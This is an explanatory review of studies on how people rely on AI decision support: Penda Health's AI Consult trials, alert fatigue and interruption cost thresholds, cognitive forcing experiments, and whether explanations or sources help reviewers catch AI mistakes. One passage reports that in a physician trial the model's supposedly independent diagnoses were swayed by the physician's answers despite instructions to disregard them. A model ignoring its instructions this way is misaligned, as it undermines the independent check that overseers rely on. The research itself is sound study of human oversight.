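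At the start of the rollout, the "left in red" rate was 35–40% among clinicians who had AI Consult and about the same among colleagues for whom the software recorded alerts without showing them. Penda reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound and began coaching in March 2025. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how to use the tool, and managers praised those who used it well. Each clinician also received their own "left in red" rate and a ranking against their peers. The rate fell to 20% in the group with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

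Coaching probably explains much of the improvement, though Penda had also been making the software faster and more reliable. Early on, red alerts didn't always appear. The model issued several for an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who later died. The software didn't yet record acknowledgements, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Any system that relies on interruptions should record whether each one appeared on the screen and what the reviewer did next.

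The "left in red" rate is useful for finding such faults but risky as a target. Clinicians can lower it by improving the treatment, by adding a missing detail to the notes or by following a wrong alert, and ranking staff on the rate rewards all three. Penda's ranking is easier to defend because Penda checked the quality of the alerts first, but a company that ranked clerks by how often they followed suggestions would encourage overreliance.

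Clinicians also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the model's first response was red in at least one category fell from 45% to 35% with AI Consult and stayed at 45–50% without it. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. Some of what clinicians learned may be how to write notes that avoid a red response, and the notes also grew longer.

### Fewer errors, but no clear change in patients' health

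The rollout was also the first of two studies. Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits (the published counts for the two groups add up to 39,579). A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March, when coaching began, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. During the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, which could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

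Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at all 16 of Penda's clinics to find out whether patients got better (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

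| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | 22 April to 16 July 2025 |
| Size | 39,849 visits, of which physicians rated 5,666 | 9,347 patients in the main analysis |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching, rankings and praise from March | No added incentives |
| Main measure | Errors in the record | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Failure in 2.2% with AI Consult and 2.0% without; adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08) |

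The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds ratio was below 1, which favours the tool. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians. The two groups had quite different mixes of clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group and 9% of those in the other group. The interval includes 1, so the trial doesn't show that the tool reduced treatment failure.

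AI Consult did improve the records. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. This is consistent with the 2025 study.

Comparing what the two studies measured makes their results easier to reconcile. The figures from the 2025 study imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI Consult. In the trial, treatment failed for only about 2% of patients. Most of what the physicians counted as errors therefore can't have led to treatment failure within two weeks. Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common illnesses clear up with little treatment, so better reasoning may barely change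 the outcome.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. If failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did, the rate would drop from 2% to about 1.7%, or roughly three fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The trial's interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, which is consistent with a benefit of that size or none. Mateen, another of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

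Encouragement may also explain part of the difference. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, and in the 2025 study the error reductions were small until coaching began. Some clinicians in the trial's comparison group may also have used AI Consult in the earlier study, which ended four days before the trial started. If they had learned from it, the two groups would have been more alike.

During the trial, the panel examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and didn't follow 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases, which suggests that underreliance was a bigger problem here than overreliance.

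But an alert can be safe and appropriate without being worth the time. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public that about half the tool's recommendations helped and that the rest were seldom wrong. One useful yellow alert prompted Njeri to check the heart of a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose. Njeri heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

Both studies used versions of GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models. A newer model could miss fewer errors, making green more reliable, and might better judge which problems warrant a pop-up. It has less room to make red alerts sounder, since physicians already approved more than nine in ten. Clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts, and it is unclear how much a better model would change that.

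### Alert fatigue

Hospitals had trouble with ignored pop-ups, such as alerts that two medicines may react badly together, long before they had language models. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a recent review, cites research by Phansalkar and colleagues in which clinicians overrode a median of 87% of these drug-interaction alerts, with rates ranging from 49% to 96% across health systems. Override rates for drug-allergy alerts can exceed 90%. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alarms can make overriding a habit, so clinicians dismiss real warnings too.

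*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that, in a study of repeated reminders by Ancker and colleagues (2017), clinicians paid less attention to each alert the more alerts they received per visit. Another review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, describes the mechanism as a shift from deliberate thinking to quick habit. It also cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. Busy shifts could have caused both the alerts and the overrides, so this doesn't prove that the alerts caused the overrides. AI agents that ask permission for one step after another may reduce attention in a similar way.

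A high override rate can mean that most alerts deserve to be dismissed, rather than that users are fatigued. One large medical centre showed clinicians an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. The centre then redesigned the system and cut the number of alerts by 75%.

Some overrides are sensible responses that the software has no other way to record. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 59.6% of its 1,243 appearances. Their most common reason, given in 22.7% of all appearances, was that they would measure the blood pressure again. Similarly, a clerk who dismisses a payment warning to phone the warehouse would be counted as overriding it, even though the warning should lead to that call. *Hospital Digital Transformation,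 Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* advises managers to look at the reasons for overrides and what happened afterwards instead of relying on a single rate.

Common remedies include sorting alerts by severity, as Penda does, and asking for a reason when someone overrides a serious one. Software can also learn which alerts a person tends to ignore and stop showing them. The evidence for all three comes from single hospitals or health systems. The last remedy seems the riskiest, because it may hide an important warning from someone who has stopped reading warnings.

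Severity levels reduce interruptions but don't prevent alert fatigue by themselves. With AI Consult, more than a third of visits still began with at least one red response, and some of Penda's clinicians complained of alert fatigue. None of these figures comes from accounts or customer service, where people may dismiss alerts more or less often.

### When an interruption pays for itself

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mistake costs €400, an interruption costs €2 of the reviewer's time, and reviewers heed half of the alerts. Let p be the chance that the case contains a mistake when the alert appears. On average, the alert saves p × 0.5 × €400, or p × €200. Interrupting is worthwhile when this exceeds €2, which means p must be more than 1%.

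Horvitz's rule for when software should act can be adapted to allow for reviewers who ignore some alerts. Under the adapted rule, the software interrupts when the probability of a mistake exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the harm from an interruption divided by the product of the harm from a mistake and the share of alerts that reviewers heed, so it rises as reviewers heed fewer alerts.

| Share of alerts heeded | Chance of a mistake above which interrupting pays |
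|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 25% | 2% |
| 13% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 10% |

The 13% row corresponds to the median override rate for drug-interaction alerts, if every override counts as ignoring the alert. When reviewers heed only 13% of alerts, an alert has to be almost four times as likely to be right as when they heed half.

Each new alert can also make the others less effective. For example, a system might show 20 alerts a day, each with a 5% chance of pointing to a real mistake. If reviewers heed half of them, each alert is worth €8 after the cost of the interruption, or €160 a day in total. The company then adds 20 weaker alerts with a 1.5% chance of being right. If reviewers still heeded half of all alerts, each new one would be worth €1 and the total would rise to €180. But if the extra alerts reduce the share heeded to 30%, the original alerts are worth only €4 each, the new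 ones lose €0.20 each, and the total falls to €76. A team that assesses each new alert separately would approve the change and lose more than half the benefit.

The same arithmetic supports having a quiet level like Penda's yellow bell. Suppose a quiet notice costs €0.05 of attention and reviewers act on 10% of them. The notice is worth showing once the chance of a mistake exceeds about 0.13%, and a pop-up becomes the better choice above about 1.2%. Below 0.13%, the software should show only that the check has finished.

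A reviewer may follow a wrong alert and change a correct decision, and the calculation so far leaves out the cost of that. If reviewers follow wrong alerts as often as right ones and each needless change costs €40 to correct, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. It would rise less if reviewers were good at recognising wrong alerts, but Penda's clinicians adopted harmful advice from version 1, which is a reason not to count on this.

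The €2 is also uncertain. In the 2025 study, the median consultation lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, and the difference was largest in visits with many checks. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. A company could measure its own cost by comparing how long similar cases take with and without a pop-up. It also needs to estimate p for each type of alert, which it can do by checking a sample of past alerts against how the cases turned out.

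### Timing on the invoice page

Any pop-up on the 100-unit invoice can wait until the clerk makes a choice. The clerk opened the invoice because of the failed match and is about to read the records anyway, and both receipts are already in view.

If the clerk links the second receipt and pays €2,000, no message is needed. If the clerk chooses €1,800 while an unmatched receipt for exactly ten units of the same item is on record, a mistake is likely, so an interruption is justified. The message should appear before the payment goes out or the supplier hears about a credit note, and it should identify the receipt: "The warehouse received ten more units under another reference." If the search finds only a loose match, such as a receipt for 12 units a month earlier, a note beside the amount is enough.

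Offices often have more time than clinics. Penda had to get its feedback to the clinician before the patient left the room, but a company that sends its payments in one batch each evening can let the clerk finish one or more cases before raising a doubt. The credit note request needs an earlier check if it goes out as soon as the clerk clicks.

A change to a supplier's bank details is harder to handle this way. If a mistake would cost €20,000 and the other numbers stay the same, interrupting is worthwhile as soon as the chance of a mistake exceeds 0.02%. Nearly every change might meet that threshold, and clerks would soon learn to click through the warning. Requiring someone to phone the supplier on a known number before every change takes effect would be safer than another pop-up.

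## Does deciding first, or being slowed down, make people check more carefully?

Pop-ups and red alerts raise a doubt after a person has started to decide. A designer can instead hold the suggestion back until the reviewer has thought about the decision. Designs that make people think before they can accept an answer are called cognitive forcing. The approach began in medicine and aviation, with checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and rules that a doctor must consider an alternative first.

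### Four ways to order the work

The simplest design shows the suggestion from the start. The clerk opens the 100-unit invoice, sees the suggested €1,800 next to the records, and accepts, changes or rejects it. This takes the least time, but anchoring is likely to be strongest because the clerk has no figure of their own to compare with the model's.

The page can instead ask for the clerk's own answer first. The clerk studies the invoice and enters a decision, the software reveals the €1,800, and the clerk keeps or changes their answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system. In the version described in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people also rate their confidence before and after seeing the advice. Forming a view without the model's influence protects the clerk's sense of control. However, the clerk has to do the whole job by hand before getting help, and can also anchor on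 their first answer.

A third option is a button that reveals the suggestion on request. This gives the clerk the most control and adds no work on cases they already understand. But once revealed, the €1,800 can anchor them just as it would if shown from the start. A clerk may also skip the button when a case looks familiar, as some clinicians did at Penda.

Finally, the software can make the clerk wait by showing a message such as "processing" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appears, in the hope that the clerk will form a view in the meantime. The clerk can't skip the wait but may spend it reading email. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of thinking from the effect of waiting. One version of a writing tool unlocks the AI once the user has visibly engaged with the task, and another unlocks it after a similar wait, whatever the user does.

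### The meal experiment

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested showing an AI's suggestion only after people clicked a button, gave their own answer or waited 30 seconds. They recruited 199 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. For comparison, some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

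The table gives the results for the first choice, the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Button, own answer first or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but much of it remained. When the AI was wrong, people with no AI still did far better than people using the forcing designs, who recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs.

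Overall accuracy didn't improve, apparently because people also rejected good advice. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore seems to have made people more sceptical in general, as well as better at spotting mistakes.

Forcing seemed to help people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues split the participants by "need for cognition", a measure of that enjoyment. In the group that scored higher, forcing cut overreliance from 77% to 57%. In the other group, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance. The difference between the groups is less clear on another measure, since forcing helped both find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, by 21 and 17 percentage points. They differed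 more in how often they got both choices right, which rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and only from 3% to 6% in the second.

People with a high need for cognition, who gained most from forcing, trusted the AI less under it (3.56 on a five-point scale, against 3.89) and were less keen to use the system often (3.44 against 3.75). The other group's ratings hardly changed. Overall, people tended to handle the AI's mistakes best with the designs they trusted and preferred least.

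### Radiologists

People paid a few dollars to judge photos of meals may not behave like professionals. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of the order of human and AI judgment with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's estimates along with each X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then clicked to reveal the estimates and could revise their answers.

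A red triangle marked every finding that the AI rated at least 60% likely. Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 71% of the marked findings, compared with 65% for those who answered first. Comparing findings just above and just below the cut-off gives a finer test, because the AI rated them almost equally likely.

| | Reported when just below the cut-off | Reported when just above it |
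|---|---|---|
| Suggestion first | 20% | 48% |
| Own answer first | 25% | 40% |

The group that answered first made nearly all its decisions before seeing a triangle, so its 15-point jump probably came from the images themselves. The other group's 28-point jump suggests that the triangle influenced people beyond what the X-ray showed.

This anchoring did little harm to average accuracy, because the AI was right more often (94% of findings) than either group of radiologists (91% and 90%). On findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who saw the AI first did slightly better when it was right (96% versus 94%) and slightly worse when it was wrong (62% versus 66%). With so few radiologists, either difference could be due to chance.

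Wrong suggestions did much more damage in an experiment on breast imaging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

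| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment had only five radiologists, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the experiment's percentages directly to practice, partly because no real AI was involved. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it shows how badly a wrong suggestion can mislead a specialist but doesn't test whether deciding first would help.

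Experience may protect people from AI errors more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 23.3% of the time, down from 63.3% without AI. For very experienced readers, the rate stayed at 63.3%.

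Some doctors already recommend deciding first. An essay in Time describes a Duke University test of a tool that looks for swelling and tiny bleeds in brain scans. The tool helped expert radiologists but often mistook harmless blurs for something dangerous. The team advised radiologists to read the scan carefully before consulting the tool.

### Do the results hold for language models?

Newer experiments confirm that wrong suggestions mislead professionals, but they give little evidence that deciding first leads to better final decisions. The most direct test is *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026). Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven saw the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other 43 first answered using ordinary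 reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The model returned its own assessment, a list of agreements and disagreements, and comments on each diagnosis.

| | Suggestion first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Veterinary radiologists: correct findings | 91% | 90% |
| Veterinary radiologists: average time per image | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |
| Physicians: diagnostic score | 85% | 82% |
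| Physicians: average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

None of these differences is statistically reliable. But physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first (95% interval 1.1 to 16). Relying on the model usually helped, because it averaged 87% alone, while the physicians who answered first averaged 75% before consulting it. Today's models are stronger than GPT-4, which strengthens the case, on average, for seeing the suggestion first. But the trial included no planted errors, so it can't show which order is safer when the model is wrong.

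It did find, unexpectedly, that the model can anchor on the person's answer when the person decides first. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the model did. The model was sometimes swayed despite instructions to disregard the physician's answers. Software can avoid this by having the model finish its suggestion before it receives the reviewer's answer.

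Offering suggestions only on request doesn't seem to give enough protection either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for physicians with error-free recommendations. The trial had no group that saw the recommendations automatically, so making them optional may still have helped a little.

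Forcing questions have had mixed results with longer AI output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts online that GPT-4o had written for tasks such as analysing product reviews. Three of the five plans contained an error. Before giving their final verdict, participants either identified the assumptions behind the plan, considered what would happen if a key step changed, did both, or had no extra question.

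People who looked for assumptions overrelied less than people who answered the "what if" question, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend asking about assumptions. But neither group differed reliably from people who had no question. An analysis that allowed for differences between tasks and participants linked the assumptions question to less accurate feedback than no question. In separate interviews, both questions led people to open parts of the plan and source documents they had skipped, but prompting people to look again evidently doesn't guarantee that they find the mistake.

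Time pressure also affects when access to AI helps. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) compared people who had access to a language model early, late, throughout or not at all while they worked on an essay. Those short of time did better with access from the start. With enough time, people who worked alone first wrote better essays, though this was only a trend. People with access from the start remembered less of the information provided than people with no access.

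Anchoring can grow under pressure even when people decide first. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, measures it by how far people move from their own answer towards the AI's:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The pathologists averaged 0.51 and leaned more on the AI when short of time. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests this may be because people fall back on a model's output when a task demands more than they can process. A clerk with a long queue is under similar time pressure.

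### The case against friction

The most serious objection is that deciding first uses up the time the AI was meant to save. Suppose a clerk takes four minutes to handle an exception by hand and one minute with a suggestion. If the clerk has to work out an answer first, the exception takes the full four minutes, plus a little time to compare the two answers. The suggestion may still be useful as a second opinion.

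The experiments above don't answer this objection. The veterinary radiologists took about as long in either order, but all of them had to examine the whole image. Among the physicians who followed the instructions, answering first added 92 seconds per case. A company that installs AI to clear a queue of invoices usually hopes to save much more time than these experiments could show.

People may also stick to their first answer. The eight radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. They revised 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. They also seemed less inclined to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption. In an experiment on predicting sale prices,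 reported in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), people stayed closest to their first answers when the AI gave no explanation.

The physicians changed their answers more than the radiologists did. After they consulted the model, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The system had set out the disagreements for them and required them to revise or keep each response, while the radiologists had to go back through a page of 33 findings. This may explain the difference, though nobody has tested it.

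People can also start completing these extra steps out of habit, without checking anything. A clerk who must enter an amount before seeing the suggestion could simply copy the invoice total every time. The experiments are too short to show how soon this would happen, since the meal task took about 15 minutes and the physicians worked for an hour. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) warns that an unchanging disclaimer may lose its effect over time, and the high override rates for hospital alerts give reason to expect the same of forcing questions. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people who were required to examine the assumptions behind only one step of the plan usually examined several, but that was in a single paid session and may not hold for people who review invoices all week.

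Reviewers may resent the extra step. The radiologists found the AI useful for 36% of images when they saw its answer before giving their own, and for 17% when they answered first. Those who answered first also rated it much lower for speeding up their work. But resentment isn't inevitable, because about 95% of the physicians in both groups said they would use their system in their daily job.

### Friction in a few cases

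Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. This would save time and might delay the habit of clicking through. There is some evidence that directing attention to particular cases works. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were deliberately wrong. Some physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating from three other models of how reliable each recommendation was. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

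Fogliato and colleagues propose showing the AI's suggestion first and asking for written reasons only when a radiologist disagrees with a high-confidence suggestion about a critical finding. That could stop people from dismissing good advice, but on the 100-unit invoice it would make the right decision harder. An invoice page should instead ask for a reason when a clerk accepts a suggestion that conflicts with another record.

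Friction makes the most obvious sense for decisions that are costly or hard to reverse. For these, a company could have the clerk and the model decide independently, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes, and send disagreements to a second clerk. But high stakes don't guarantee that friction will help. Among the veterinary radiologists, the order made almost no difference for flagged findings that needed urgent care. They reported 67% of these when they saw the AI's answer first and 65% when they gave their own first. For less critical findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it is only tentative evidence that experts already take care when a case looks serious. If they do, friction could be most useful for costly decisions that look routine, such as accepting a new bank account number in an ordinary supplier update.

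Whether forcing saves money depends partly on how long the extra step takes. For a rough calculation, suppose staff time costs €0.50 a minute, 5% of suggestions are wrong, and forcing reduces acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 percentage points, as in the meal experiment. Each use of forcing then saves, on average, 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.8% of the cost of a missed mistake. The table shows how much a missed mistake must cost for forcing to be worth the staff time.

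| | Full answer first (3 extra minutes) | One short question (10 extra seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| If reviewers reject no more right suggestions | €188 | €10 |
| If they also reject 5% more of the right ones, at €10 each | €247 | €70 |

If correcting the €200 underpayment costs €40 in staff time, having clerks work out a full answer first isn't worthwhile. A short question is worthwhile, but only if it doesn't make clerks reject many more correct suggestions. The question may also catch fewer mistakes than the figures assume, so a company would have to test it. A €20,000 payment to the wrong bank account exceeds every threshold in the table.

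### What to ask about the 100-unit invoice

"How much should we pay?" would be a poor question to ask. A clerk who looks only at the 90 units received under this order will probably multiply by €20 and enter €1,800. The page would then show the same amount, and the clerk could take the agreement as confirmation, even though both answers came from the same incomplete records.

It would be better to ask the clerk what happened to the other ten units, with the choices "never arrived", "came in another delivery" and "don't know yet". Both receipts stay in view while the clerk answers, and only the proposed payment is hidden. If the clerk chooses "came in another delivery", the page shows the suggestion with a note that it counts only the 90 units under this order. If the clerk doesn't know, the page shows the warehouse's phone number, because a clerk who is forced to guess might then defend the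 guess.

The other forms of friction suit this invoice less well. A 30-second wait doesn't direct the clerk to the second receipt. If the clerk has to press a button to see the suggestion, they may think the arithmetic is obvious, never press it, and still pay €1,800.

Asking the clerk isn't worthwhile when they can check the suggestion at a glance, as with a misspelt supplier name, or when a mistake is easy to undo, such as sending a query to the wrong colleague. The clerk also needs information to base an answer on, so if no record or person can explain the missing units yet, the invoice should wait.

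When someone requests a change to a supplier's bank details, the clerk should phone the supplier before seeing the proposed account number. The clerk types in the number the supplier reads out. The page shows the number from the change request only after that, and the software compares the two. If they differ, the old details stay in place until someone finds out why.

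## Which reasons, sources and confidence signals help people catch mistakes?

A clerk who stops to think about the €1,800 still needs something to judge it by. In experiments, showing people the model's reasons has often made them more willing to accept a wrong answer, even though the hope is that a bad reason will expose a bad suggestion.

### How an explanation can backfire

Many early studies reported that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was nearly always more accurate than the people. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Agreeing with the AI more often would have raised their scores, whether or not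 they understood the explanations.

Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as its users. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school entrance test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and the rest also saw an explanation. In the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the answer. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

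On the beer reviews, people alone averaged 82% accuracy and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either, averaging 89%. Those who also saw an explanation averaged 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone in any of the three tasks, even when a person chose what to highlight. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. This did not happen on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could recognise the AI's mistakes there without help.

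Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for the opposite answer when the AI's confidence in a review was below about 89%. The cut-off was sensible because seven of the AI's eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews fell below it. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. They still had to notice the one mistake above the cut-off, and when they doubted the AI, they had to work out the right answer themselves.

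### Explanations and verification cost

A later theory suggests why these explanations failed. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In the invented example used earlier, 5% of suggestions are wrong, correcting a mistake costs €40, and a minute of staff time costs €0.50. A check that always finds the mistake is therefore worth €2 (5% of €40), or four minutes of staff time. It is reasonable for a clerk to skip a ten-minute search of the warehouse's files, but skipping the same check would be hard to defend if it took 20 seconds.

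On this theory, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five online maze experiments with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits they could reach, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's choice of exit, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze.

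The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). It made no reliable difference in the smaller ones, which people could solve themselves with less effort. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same route but were tedious to follow, and people who received them overrelied about as much as those with no explanation. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent.

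In a small exploratory test, the AI's route through a maze turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But the errors were unusually easy to expose, because every wrong route went through a wall. The reasoning behind the €1,800 has no such visible flaw.

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) proposed as a general rule that an explanation helps with a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They listed 29 published tests. In all five where the explanation made verification possible, people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation was enough to get that result. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known, so the list is better as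 an illustration of their theory than as a test of it.

Fok and Weld also describe a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. If the AI draws a route to one exit, a person can check that the route is open but not that it is the shortest. They predict that people would need to see the best route to every exit. The invoice claim "Ten units were not received" is hard to check for the same reason. It covers all the deliveries, so a person can't confirm it from one receipt.

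| What the page gives as the reason | What the clerk can check on the page | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| "10 units were not received" | Nothing | Search for other deliveries or ring the warehouse |
| "Ordered 100, received 90, so 10 are missing" | The subtraction, which is correct | The same search or phone call |
| A list of every receipt for this order, including possible matches under other references | Whether the quantities add up to 100 | Confirm that the second delivery belongs to this order |

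The first two reasons sound adequate but don't save the clerk any work. The list takes a few seconds to read and includes the fact that contradicts the suggestion.

By this standard, an explanation of a single decision doesn't have to describe how the model actually reached its answer, which matters because users can't tell whether a language model's stated reasons match its internal process. A developer investigating why the model keeps missing split deliveries would need an accurate account of that process much more than the clerk does.

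### Do people look at the sources?

A source can make an answer easier to check only if someone opens it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people in the US eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers prepared the responses with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Some contained only the answer, and others added a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both.

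| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed Theta when it was right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Followed Theta when it was wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to follow a right answer and less likely to follow a wrong one. Explanations also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. When the AI was wrong, 65% of people wanted to ask one if it gave only its answer, compared with 28% if it also gave an explanation.

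People caught the most errors when they saw sources without an explanation, but adding an explanation can lead to more correct decisions overall. It raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, sources alone would lead to more correct decisions only if the AI was wrong more than about 43% of the time. If it was wrong 5% of the time, people would be right in about 77% of cases with both and 71% with sources alone. A company that cares mainly about rare, expensive mistakes might still prefer sources alone.

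Most people (189 of 308) never opened a link, and links were opened in about a quarter of the tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, against 24% for those who didn't. Those who opened links may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with. They still answered incorrectly nearly two thirds of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

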